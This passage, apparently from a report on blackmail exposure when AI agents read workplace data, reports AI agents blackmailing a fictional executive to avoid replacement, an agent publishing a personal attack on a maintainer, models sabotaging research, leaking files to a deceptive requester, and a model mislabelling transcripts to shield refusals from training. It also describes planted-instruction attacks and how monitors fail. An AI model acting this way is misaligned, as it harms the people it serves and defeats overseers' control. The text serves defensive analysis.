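The rule also cannot stop people from passing on what they already know or can read alone. In 2017 Reality Winner, another NSA contractor, printed a classified report that she could read without anyone's approval and mailed it to a news site. An engineer can describe a training method from memory or photograph a screen, and an administrator can explain how the approval system works and who is on duty. As copying becomes harder, a blackmailer may ask for this kind of information instead. It is usually worth less than the file, but the employee can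 provide it without any colleague noticing. The main protection is to limit what each person can read.

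## Limiting what AI agents can read

An AI agent that handles an employee's mail can often read the whole mailbox, and sometimes the company's chat and shared files. People have long written things at work that a blackmailer could use, but these were scattered across different systems, and an agent with this access can connect them. For example, it might infer an affair from a hotel receipt, a repeated gap in a calendar and an apologetic chat message, each of which would mean little alone.

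The number of possible connections between items grows faster than the number of items. Suppose mail, chat and files each hold ten items about one person, and any two items together might reveal something compromising. An agent confined to one system can compare 45 pairs, so three agents, each confined to a different system, can compare 135 in total. One agent that reads all three systems can compare 435. More than two-thirds of those pairs span two systems, and an employer can prevent agents from comparing them by giving each agent access to only one system and no shared memory.

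An agent's access can lead to blackmail in four ways. The agent may use a secret itself, an outsider may steer it with instructions planted in text that it reads, an insider may question it about colleagues, or a thief may copy its memory and logs. A better-behaved model reduces the first risk but does nothing about theft. Data minimisation reduces all four, because an agent cannot use or leak what it has never read.

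### Agents that make the threat themselves

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes simulations from 2025 in which 16 models from several developers each managed a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. In the main version, the model also had a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 and Llama 4 Maverick in none. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflicting goal, no model blackmailed anyone. Opus 4 still used blackmail in 37% of runs when directly instructed not to use personal affairs as leverage.

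The researchers wrote an artificial scenario in which blackmail looked like the only way to prevent the replacement, and they revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They also put the affair and the shutdown plan close together in a small batch of mail, which may have prompted the models to connect them. Anthropic knew of no such case outside a simulation. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said that the exercise was meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people". The percentages therefore don't predict what agents do in ordinary offices, but the experiment does show that a model can recognise a secret as leverage without anyone pointing it out, and that telling it not to use the secret is a weak protection.

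Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. In one experiment, training on examples of good behaviour lowered the rate of misconduct across three such tests from 22% to 15%, and adding the reasons for that behaviour lowered it to 3%. However, Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's misconduct rate fell to almost zero after training on scenarios that resembled the test, but that it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

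A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising an evaluation, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%. A test can also miss blackmail by chance. A model that never resorts to blackmail in 100 runs could still have a true rate of about 3% in that scenario, since a model with that rate has roughly a 5% chance of 100 clean runs (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In new simulations of other kinds of misconduct, Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a research project in 11 of 20 runs. They had searched for scenarios that produce failures, so this rate does not describe normal use.

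Real incidents are scarce. Lynch and colleagues describe one in which a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. This was coercive, but the agent published its material instead of threatening to. Another incident is closer to blackmail, but its only source is one investor. According to Inc. Russia, Barmak Meftah of Ballistic Ventures told TechCrunch's podcast *Equity* that when an employee tried to stop an agent from doing something, it searched the employee's inbox and threatened to send compromising messages to the board. Nobody has verified the story, and Meftah's fund has invested in a company that sells monitoring for AI agents.

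An employer can control what a model reads more reliably than how it behaves. Anthropic advises companies to compare the information a model can access with what the people it deals with need to know, and to require human approval for irreversible actions.

### A channel for the agent's objections

Francesca Gomez tested a different protection in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025). She reran Anthropic's blackmail scenario with ten models and gave them a channel for raising concerns that was outside the executive's control and guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Averaged over all models and conditions, blackmail fell from 38.73% of runs without any protection to 1.21% with the channel.

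The likely explanation is similar to the argument for amnesty. Anthropic's scenario left the agent only a harmful way to object, and the channel gave it a harmless one. Most workplaces already offer an agent some harmless alternative, so the improvement there would probably be smaller. The average also covers models that differ widely, and those that recognise the story as a test may use the channel for that reason.

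A real company would also have to honour the pause. If an agent could delay its own replacement by filing a concern, its operators would lose some control over it, so the company would need to limit how long a pause lasts and which decisions it covers. The agent's report might also reveal the secret to the reviewers. A form with fields for the disputed decision and the agent's reasons for objecting, but none for personal matters, would reduce that risk. The channel would not protect against outsiders, curious colleagues or thieves, so it can supplement data minimisation but not replace it.

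### Planted instructions

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. An agent that reads an instruction in a message may therefore follow it as though the agent's user had written it. Anyone who can email an employee can try to steer that employee's agent without a password, because the agent is already logged in.

Deception can also get an AI agent to disclose confidential files. In another of Anthropic's simulations, the models had access to a defence contractor's confidential blueprints, and someone claiming to represent a rival company asked for them by message. The models' assigned goal favoured the rival, but nobody was threatening to replace them. Every model sent the blueprints in some runs, with rates ranging from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for three others, although none had specific evidence that the sender was genuine.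 A blackmailer could send a similar request for private correspondence.

### Insiders who question the agent

Many companies give staff an AI tool that searches internal documents. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI staff had found an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room that executives used. The complaint alleges that he used an internal productivity tool to look up meeting calendars, room capacities and the places where executives met outside partners (Anews, *Former OpenAI engineer booked flight to Saudi Arabia before arrest*, 2026). According to a court filing cited in a Reuters report carried by NDTV, he used a staff AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He allegedly also used it to find out who at OpenAI was likely to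 attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026) quotes a filing that leaves open whether he wanted to help a foreign government, his own business prospects or both. None of these accounts alleges blackmail.

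The case is still relevant to blackmail exposure because of the kind of information involved. Room bookings and travel plans are hardly secret, and many employees have good reasons to see them. But an employee who asked ten colleagues which executives were meeting a foreign minister, and where, would probably have made someone curious. A search tool lets the employee get the same answers without asking a colleague. If it also covers mail or personnel files, similar questions could reveal an executive's debts or illness.

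Permissions that were tolerable when searching was slow may be too broad for AI agents. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The code's size and complexity may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search through it. OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

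A model may help an insider use a document in a way the document itself forbids. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a user who wanted a fellow board member's vote asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for confidential material about him. The model found a restricted personnel note about an undisclosed relationship and drafted a veiled threat based on it, even though the note prohibited its use in governance discussions. If a rule in the filing system had kept the agent from opening the note, the model could not have used it in the threat.

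### Stolen memory and logs

Many agents keep notes between tasks to remember a user's preferences, and the companies that run them log what users asked, what the agents opened and what they answered. A thief who copies a mailbox still has to search it, but an agent's notes may already contain a one-line summary of the user's divorce and money worries. Deleting the original messages does not delete that line. The 2015 theft of US clearance records did similar damage because investigators had already gathered people's secrets in one place.

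Employees' conversations with chatbots can also contain blackmail material, since people ask chatbots about their health, marriages and legal trouble. NDTV reports that, according to the security company Hacktron AI, three of its researchers used an Anthropic model in July 2026 to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. The researchers told OpenAI what they had found, but a criminal who did the same could have read the conversations and told no one.

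### Permission for one task

The simplest defence is to give an agent access only to what its current task requires. The employer's software issues a token, a digital pass that specifies which data the agent may open, what it may do with them and when the pass expires. The system that holds the data checks the token, so an agent that makes a mistake or is manipulated cannot widen its own access.

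Suppose an engineer asks an assistant to schedule an hour-long meeting with Ana, a supplier who is also a friend. With full mailbox access, the assistant searches for Ana's name and reads 60 messages to learn when she prefers to meet. In one, the engineer tells her about his gambling debts. That message is now in the assistant's context and in the log, and a note such as "prefers mornings, short of money" may enter its memory.

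With access only to calendars, the assistant receives a list of the hours when the engineer and the other person are both free. It proposes Tuesday at ten, the engineer agrees, and the software sends a standard invitation. The list should leave out appointment titles, because a title such as "clinic" or "solicitor" can reveal as much as a message.

| Danger | Full mailbox | Free and busy times only |
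|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a threat | It has read about the debts | It knows only when people are busy |
| A message contains planted instructions | The agent may read and follow them | The agent opens no messages |
| A colleague questions the agent | The answer may mention the debts | The answer gives hours |
| A thief copies its memory and logs | Messages and notes about them | A list of times |

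The narrower access is somewhat less convenient. Ana may have said in a message that she can't do Tuesdays, and her calendar may not show it. The engineer can then give the assistant that one message. If he has to find a message for two of the 20 meetings he arranges each month, and each search takes 30 seconds, he loses a minute a month.

Making tokens expire quickly also helps. If each token lasts ten minutes and the assistant receives three a day, a thief who steals them all has access for at most 30 minutes, about 2% of the day. A thief who controls the assistant continuously can wait for the next token, but can still read only calendars.

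Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) object in *AirGapAgent* that fixed access rules do not scale, because someone has to decide beforehand which data suit each of a growing number of situations. This is a serious problem for a personal assistant that might book a doctor's appointment one day and file a tax return the next. It matters less to a company that can write rules for its 20 most common requests and send the rest to a person. The company should not let the agent ask its user for broader access whenever something is missing, because users will soon approve requests without reading them, as inattentive approvers do under a two-person rule.

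### Search, filters and separated instructions

Some tasks do require the contents of emails. For these, a search service can query the mailbox without giving the agent direct access to it. The service splits the messages into short passages and gives the agent perhaps five that match its question.

A search service that returns only a few passages per question reduces what the agent reads by accident, but does not stop it from asking again. At five passages per question, 200 questions can yield 1,000 passages, so the service needs a limit for each task. Relevant passages can also be private. A search for an executive's plans on Tuesday may correctly return a message about dinner with someone he is seeing in secret. The service's index is also another copy of the mailbox that the employer has to protect and eventually delete.

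A filter can check whether material is appropriate as well as relevant. Bagdasarian and colleagues built one from two language models. The user describes the task, for example booking a restaurant. One model reads the user's data and selects what that task requires, such as a name and phone number. The other model talks to the restaurant and receives only that selection. If the restaurant asks for more, the request goes back to the user.

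Tests of the design used invented user profiles and outsiders who tried to obtain private facts. An agent that ran on Gemini Ultra and had all the data protected 94% of the private information from ordinary questions. After a single message that misrepresented the situation, for instance by inventing an emergency, it protected only 45%. With the filter it protected 97%, but was slightly less useful. The models are now old and the percentages are out of date, but the reason for the improvement still holds. The outsider's message reached only the model that had no secrets to reveal.

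A mailbox is harder to filter than the profiles in this experiment, which consisted of labelled items such as "dietary restrictions". Anyone can also write to a mailbox, so planted instructions could reach the filter. The filter should therefore have no tools for sending messages, and the employer should treat what it selects as possibly tampered with. If each task carried even a 3% chance of releasing a particular private fact, the chance of releasing it at least once in 20 independent tasks would be 46% (1 − 0.97²⁰). In practice a filter probably repeats its mistakes, so it would release some facts almost every time and others never.

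An employer can also separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan, such as "find the date in Ana's message, then create an event". A second model reads the message but has no tools, and ordinary software accepts only a date from it. An instruction hidden in the message could make the date wrong, but it could not add a step that forwards the mailbox to a stranger. This protection is lost if the second model can pass free text to the first, because that text could include the hidden instruction.

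Under this design, an assistant cannot carry out a request such as "do whatever Ana asks," because it would have to take instructions from Ana's message. The software could show the employee her request and ask him to confirm each action, but this is slower. The design also does not restrain a malicious employee, because it treats his questions as trusted instructions. The employer has to rely on permissions and logs to guard against him.

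### What the benchmarks measure

Privacy benchmarks for agents mostly build on contextual integrity, a theory set out by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum in 2004 that defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. The theory suits blackmail well because a blackmailer's leverage usually comes from a secret that some people may properly know but a particular audience may not. For example, an engineer's doctor and wife may know about his addiction while his employer does not.

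Benchmarks differ in what they count as a leak. PrivacyLens, from 2024, was an early study of the privacy risks of models that act as agents. AgentDAM, from 2025, tests whether agents that use websites follow data minimisation. *PrivacyFlow* explains that AgentDAM puts sensitive data in the task prompt and counts any use of the data as a leak. This makes scoring simple, but sharing data with a doctor counts as the same failure as sharing it with a stranger.

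What an agent has read matters most for blackmail exposure, even if the agent never repeats it. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) measures this by auditing the data agents acquire as well as what they disclose. A prompt that told agents to respect privacy left more than half of the risk, and marking material as confidential made leakage worse. Similarly, in the blackmail simulation, Opus 4's blackmail rate was still 37% under a direct instruction. Instructions and labels are easy to add, but an employer shouldn't count on them to protect material that the agent can open.

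Agents are also worst at protecting the kind of information blackmailers use. *AgentCIScope* (2026) finds that they guard credit card numbers and other explicit identifiers much more reliably than details whose sensitivity depends on context, such as what a person likes. In its opening example, an agent running GPT-6 Astra shares too much when a recruiter asks it to send an update about a job candidate from Gmail and Google Docs. Evidence of an affair, unlike a card number, has no recognisable format. In an earlier version of Anthropic's blackmail test, the model inferred the affair from an email about a tie left under a bed. A filter for sensitive words would have let that email through.

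Testing what an agent can piece together across tasks is harder. PiSAs, a 2026 benchmark for systems with many users, specifies who may see each fact but evaluates every task separately, according to *PrivacyFlow*. An agent could pass each task and still gather, over a month, three individually harmless facts that are damaging together. Until tests cover this, clearing an agent's memory after each task is safer.

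A leakage score also means little without a measure of usefulness, because an agent that can't read anything would get a perfect score. An employer choosing between designs should test each one on tasks common in its own work and record how many the agent completes, how often it has to ask for help and how many private facts it reads.

### Short retention and access logs

If a company keeps an agent's conversations for 30 days instead of three years, a single theft exposes about a thirty-sixth as much. Notes that must be kept longer can leave out the reasons for what they record. For example, an assistant needs to remember that a user takes no meetings on Thursday afternoons, but not that he sees a therapist then.

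An access log can record which agent opened which item, for whom, when and for what task, without storing the item's text. In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, Graves (2026) proposes that intelligence agencies appoint officers to review which agents accessed which data and whether they behaved differently when the stakes were high. She also wants agencies to recheck models periodically, as governments do with cleared staff. If an agent turns out to be unreliable, the log shows which information the agent could have misused and who needs a warning.

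The Alfozan case suggests that logs can provide evidence but may not lead to early detection. Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב* dates the alleged questions about rooms and meetings from 17 August to 16 September. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors say he installed the recorder on 28 September, six weeks after the first alleged question. By these accounts, the records became evidence after staff had found the device.

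Automatic alerts could produce many false alarms because staff ask so many innocent questions. If staff ask a tool 100,000 questions a day and an alert wrongly flags one in a thousand, the security team receives 100 false alarms daily. The team could instead look for repeated questions about the same person from someone who does not work with them. The tool could also tell executives how many people outside their teams had asked about their travel that week. Executives would notice an unusual number sooner than an analyst who doesn't know their plans.

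### Security monitoring wants the same messages

Security teams have good reasons to read what data minimisation would hide or delete, because a message may contain a blackmail threat, a stolen file or a planted instruction. Old records can matter too. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of security tests. In August it found a fourth, which dated from January. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 90 days, it would have lost the record of that incident by the end of April.

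A security tool that reads all staff mail creates the same dangers as any other agent with that access. It can connect scattered facts, a dishonest analyst can query it, and a thief can copy its findings. Employees who know it reads everything may also be less willing to write to a counsellor or to the amnesty channel.

Keeping records for investigators creates less blackmail risk when the records contain few private facts. Transcripts of a model attempting a hacking test contain little about anyone's private life, so a developer can keep them for years with little risk to its staff. An executive's correspondence with an assistant is far more sensitive. A single retention period for both would either be too short for investigators or leave the executive exposed for too long.

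For records that hold both kinds of information, an employer could separate the agent's actions from the text it read:

| Record | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Which items an agent opened and whom it wrote to | Security staff | A year or more |
| The text of prompts, messages and answers | Nobody without two approvals | A few months, in encrypted storage |
| An agent's notes about a user | The user | Until the task ends, unless the user keeps them |
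| Messages to counsellors, lawyers and the amnesty channel | Only the recipient | Outside monitoring altogether |

The periods are untested examples. Encrypted storage lets an employer keep text for an investigation without letting anyone browse it in the meantime. The employer can split the key among several people, so that an investigator needs two of them to agree, and can require the investigator to name the employee, the dates and the reason. A thief who copies the storage without the key can't read it. Encrypted storage doesn't detect problems, so something still has to examine messages as they arrive.

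An automatic scanner can check each message for a threat, a planted instruction or an outgoing secret file less intrusively than a general assistant can. It can report only the category and the message's identifier, and keep no copy. It should have no memory and no way to write to anyone except the security team. If it finds evidence of an affair but no threat, it should report nothing, because an affair is not a security incident and a record of it would make the employee easier to blackmail.

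The scanner's reports may depend on what it has been told about their consequences. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. When they told Claude Opus 4.8 that a correct label would help train such refusals away, it gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases, compared with 3.3% when they reversed the stated consequence. With a stricter definition of the labels, it was correct in 92.2% of cases even under the first prompt. The researchers had chosen cases that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so the effect may be weaker with ordinary mail. Still, an employer that uses a model as a scanner should define precisely what to report, leave out what will happen to the employee, and have people check a sample of the messages the model does not report. That sample will contain private messages, so the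 checkers should work under the same two-approval rule as investigators.

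## Staff at AI developers

Large AI developers already use two-person rules and access limits to protect their model weights. They have published much less about how they would treat an employee who reported a threat or a compromising secret.

### What developers have announced

In May 2025 Anthropic announced security measures that included requiring two people to approve access to model weights and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that store them. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 gigabyte an hour. An engineer acting under threat would need 2,000 hours, almost 12 weeks, to send out a full copy, which would give the company time to notice and the engineer time to ask for help. But Anthropic's safety policy at the time did not require these measures to stop sophisticated or state-compromised insiders, who include many of the people a foreign intelligence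 service would most want to blackmail. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

OpenAI describes its protections in more general terms. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quotes a company post that lists access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and an insider-risk programme. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* relays a 2025 Financial Times report that the company had cut the number of employees who could see sensitive work and blocked outside connections unless someone approved them. OpenAI's job advertisement *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* describes investigators who look for abuse of access and work closely with HR and legal.

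Google and OpenAI had also made their staff screening stricter by June 2024, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Empresas do Vale do Silício reforçam segurança após casos de espionagem chinesa* (2024), which relied on people working at the companies. Neither company appears to have published a list of what it checks.

The counter-espionage training is better documented. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, describes a scenario that OpenAI presents to its staff, in which a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground, asks about work, and turns out to be a spy. Other sessions cover offers of money and romantic approaches. OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar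 warnings. The companies are also hiring counter-intelligence specialists. Revelio Labs, which tracks recruitment, told The Straits Times that these jobs are new at frontier AI firms and mostly pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

This training could prevent some blackmail by helping an employee recognise an approach before there is anything to hide. It does less for an employee who already has something to hide, such as having gone home with a stranger who approached them. Martin and Mercer divide personnel security into checks before a person gets access, measures afterwards, and foundations such as governance and culture. The measures afterwards include monitoring and "aftercare". Developers have advertised monitoring jobs but have told the public almost nothing about aftercare.

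### RAND's levels and the European code

The usual standard for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. The report lists 38 ways to attack a developer and sets out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
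| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The same services' top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A disgruntled engineer acting alone belongs at level 3. A foreign intelligence service that coerces the same engineer gains access it would otherwise have to get by hacking, and it adds money, patience and technical advice. A company that can stop a disgruntled employee acting alone may therefore still fail to stop one who is being coerced. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, states that current best practice at AI developers does not reach level 5.

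Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for that level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They acknowledge help from the security chief of OpenAI and a deputy security chief of Anthropic, but this does not mean that either company has adopted the draft. The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone must fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire, and the company must interview people at the two most sensitive levels and their references. It must repeat the screening every 18 months for the least sensitive jobs and every 13 months for the most sensitive. Employees at the third level must report foreign contacts, and those at the fourth must also give notice of travel. Only people at the fifth may enter the most secure rooms unescorted, and two of them must be present.

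Thiergart and colleagues call this the closest a private company can feasibly get to a government clearance, and they doubt that it is enough. They suggest that developers may need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers to vet people well enough for level 5. They leave the rules for judging disclosures to a separate document, although those rules will largely determine whether people answer honestly.

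The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is less demanding and already in use. Developers that sign it commit to protecting unreleased weights against insiders, including AI models that might copy themselves. Its security terms cover background checks on people who could read or change those weights and training for staff to recognise and report insider threats. The code does not prescribe a clearance system or how a company should treat an employee who reports blackmail.

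*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to describe how they manage risks and then follow their own plan, but set no minimum standard for the plan. A developer could therefore comply with a plan that barely mentions coercion.

### What outsiders have checked

Most of what the public knows about these protections comes from the companies or from unnamed employees.

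| Practice | Basis for the claim | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Two approvals for access to weights | Anthropic's announcement | Apparently none published |
| Strict controls on weights and sensitive code | OpenAI's statements to Reuters | Break-ins tested other systems |
| Stricter staff screening | Unnamed people at the companies | Apparently none published |
| Counter-espionage training | Unnamed people familiar with it | None on whether it changes behaviour |

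The break-ins show that some internal systems were weak. The three Hacktron researchers who broke into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 also reached the company's main code repository, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. OpenAI says the repository does not contain model weights. In late October another security firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had reached Slack channels where Anthropic staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic acknowledged that the data included business contacts and basic account records.

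On 2 November OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test its defences. Such tests can make staff messages harder to steal, but they don't measure whether an engineer would report a threat.

An auditor could check more of this without reading anyone's secrets. The auditor could count the people who can reach the weights and check a sample of exports to confirm that two people approved each one. An anonymous staff survey could ask whether employees know where to report blackmail and whether they expect to keep their jobs afterwards. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers give regulators a confidential annex listing their vetting methods and the number of people at each access level, since a public version might help a malicious insider. CPO Magazine reports that Illinois has passed a law requiring an annual outside audit of developers' security safeguards. Those audits will miss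 the risk of staff being blackmailed if auditors read "safeguards" as covering only computers.

Employees have reason to want the outside check. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had warned company leaders about security since before the end of 2022, and some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and one person said it reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026, but none of these accounts shows how well the controls work.

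### Whether clearance-style disclosure could transfer

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should adapt government vetting for staff with sensitive access. Commercial background checks usually cover only criminal records and past jobs, and the paper claims that they cannot identify financial vulnerability to blackmail, contacts with foreign intelligence or susceptibility to coercion. It proposes either extending government clearances to some AI researchers or running a tailored investigation that uses parts of the clearance process without granting a clearance.

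The claim is mostly right, since no commercial database lists affairs or threatened relatives. It is a little too strong about money, because an employer can often buy a credit report with the applicant's consent.

The evidence for enhanced vetting is thinner. Gekker and colleagues cite North Koreans who obtained remote jobs with stolen identities and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Neither case is known to have involved blackmail, and better identity checks would have been the obvious defence against the North Koreans. The experts they consulted ranked enhanced vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness and left it out of their ten most important priorities. The ranking reflects the informed opinion of only 14 people, who took part in a scoring workshop. Gekker and colleagues also warn that overly strict vetting can slow research and put off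 talented applicants.

Clearance investigators learn such secrets mainly by asking people, so the value of a private version depends on whether employees answer. The earlier decision model gives a rough idea of their incentives. In it, an unprotected target expected to lose 50 under blackmail, or 28 if the employer already knew the secret. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 2% chance of ever facing blackmail. Disclosing the secret now reduces the expected loss from blackmail by 0.02 × (50 − 28) = 0.44. The employee is better off hiding it unless the loss from the employer's reaction would be smaller than 0.44, and in the model that loss was 60.

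A government can change this calculation by punishing concealment. If investigators have a 10% chance of finding the secret, and being caught hiding it does 60 units of harm, concealment carries a further expected harm of 6. Disclosure is then worthwhile if the reaction does less than 6.44 units of harm, up from 0.44. A company that can't investigate can't raise that threshold much above 0.44, so it has to make disclosure nearly painless.

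A company lacks several other things that make the government system tolerable:

- **Investigative power.** Lying on a federal clearance form is a crime, and investigators can search government records. A company can dismiss a liar, but only if it finds out.
- **Confidentiality.** Federal privacy law restricts what agencies may do with clearance files. A private file is easier to reach in litigation, and a spouse's lawyer could try to obtain it in a divorce.
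- **Appeal.** A contractor's employee can see the government's allegations and ask for a hearing. Many private employees in the United States can lose their jobs without either.
- **Distance from the boss.** The judge who hears a clearance case does not set the applicant's bonus. At OpenAI, by its own advertisement, insider-threat investigators work closely with HR.

Cooperation with HR makes sense when someone is stealing files, since HR may know about a grievance or a resignation, but it is a bad arrangement for receiving secrets from people who have done nothing to harm the company.

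A developer could keep most of the benefit while asking far fewer people for much less detail. If 50 of its 2,000 employees can reach the weights, it should ask only those 50, which avoids creating files on the other 1,950. It could ask them whether anything in their lives might let someone pressure them into misusing that access, and offer a confidential conversation to anyone who is unsure. The company would then record what protection each person needs, but not the details of their situation. Some people with a serious secret would still answer no, so the two-person rule would have to remain in place for everyone.

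### What employment law allows

A private employer that copied the whole clearance process would break the law in many places. In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting lie-detector tests. The act exempts some theft investigations and certain security and drug companies, and it does not stop the federal government from testing some contractors' staff.

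Developers lose little by not having the polygraph. In 2003 a committee of the US National Academies considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people that included 10 spies. A polygraph test set to catch eight of the spies would also have failed about 1,600 innocent people. Blackmail exposure is more common than spying, but a developer that treated everyone who failed as a danger would still lose many harmless employees and learn little about why they had failed.

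The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from asking applicants about disabilities before making a job offer. After an offer, an employer can ask medical questions if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. Once someone is working, medical questions must relate to the job and be necessary for the business, and the employer must keep the answers in separate confidential files. The clearance questionnaire's questions about psychological conditions therefore don't belong on an AI company's application form. A company can still ask whether an employee needs help, provided it doesn't make treatment look like a security offence.

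European law is stricter. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, and allows private employers to process criminal records only where national or EU law authorises it. Employers can seldom rely on consent, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer's request. The regulation also requires employers to collect only the data they need, and usually lets people see what an organisation holds about them. Britain has kept similar rules. A developer with offices in San Francisco, London and Zurich would struggle to justify using the same detailed questionnaire in all three.

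In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to prepare an investigative report on someone must tell that person the inquiry's scope, get their written authorisation and let them request a copy, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the US Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not hand a counter-intelligence assessment to the candidate.

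He has a point if the candidate is working for a foreign service. But most candidates aren't, and getting a copy of the report may be their only chance to correct a mistaken identity or explain an innocent contact. A company could withhold an informant's name while still telling the candidate what the concern is. California would probably have to change its law to permit even that compromise.

Under these laws, a company can still build the protective half of a clearance system. It can limit access, hire a confidential adviser, pay for a lawyer and promise not to dismiss people who ask for help.

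### Staff with relatives abroad

An engineer with no secrets can still be pressured through a mother who lives under a government that threatens people's families. Telling the employer about her lets it prepare but doesn't remove the leverage, as Tumanova's case showed during the Cold War. Bill Priestap, a former head of counter-intelligence at the FBI, told Folha de S.Paulo that someone with ties to certain countries may be vulnerable even if they wish the company no harm.

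One response would be to deny foreign nationals access to frontier models. Just Security reports that US officials suggested such a ban in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could receive two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access. The department lifted the order on 30 June, but it could issue another for a different model.

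A lasting ban would remove a large part of the workforce. According to figures that Just Security cites, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Among researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024, 38% earned their first degree in China. Many of those excluded would find work elsewhere, including in China, which actively recruits them.

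Nationality is also a poor measure of this risk. Suppose a developer employs 400 foreign nationals and a government could coerce 1% of them through relatives. Excluding all 400 would remove those four people along with 396 who posed no such risk, including any whose whole family lives in California. It would also miss American citizens whose parents live under that government. US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, with exceptions for jobs governed by federal security rules.

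Screening tools draw on more data, but they can still lead employers to judge staff by their backgrounds. Saxena's *Google, OpenAI Scrutinise Staff Amid Fear of China Spying* describes Strider Technologies, a company that collects information on how foreign agencies recruit people and flags individuals for further checks. An employer that treats a flag as proof of wrongdoing will mostly punish people for where they studied and whom they know. In 2024, Folha de S.Paulo was already noting concern about growing xenophobia in technology companies.

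Export-control rules offer a better starting point. They sometimes require defence companies to screen foreign employees for "substantive contacts", such as regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business ties there. Just Security recommends that AI developers adapt this method and give the heaviest vetting to the few people who could move model weights or disable safeguards. Contacts are more informative than nationality, but the method still counts against someone who calls home every week. An employer that discovers such a tie should look for ways to reduce the danger before it considers refusing access.

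Limiting an employee's access protects her family as well as the company. If an engineer can read only the code for her own project and can't export model weights, a foreign intelligence service gains less by threatening her mother. The company should apply the limit to everyone in the same job and publish it. If it applied only to Chinese or Iranian staff, colleagues would soon notice, and the limit would reveal who had relatives to threaten. Export law will still require restrictions on individuals in some cases. Just Security notes that current rules deny licences for military technical data to Chinese nationals, and suggests excluding them only from work such as certain weapons evaluations.

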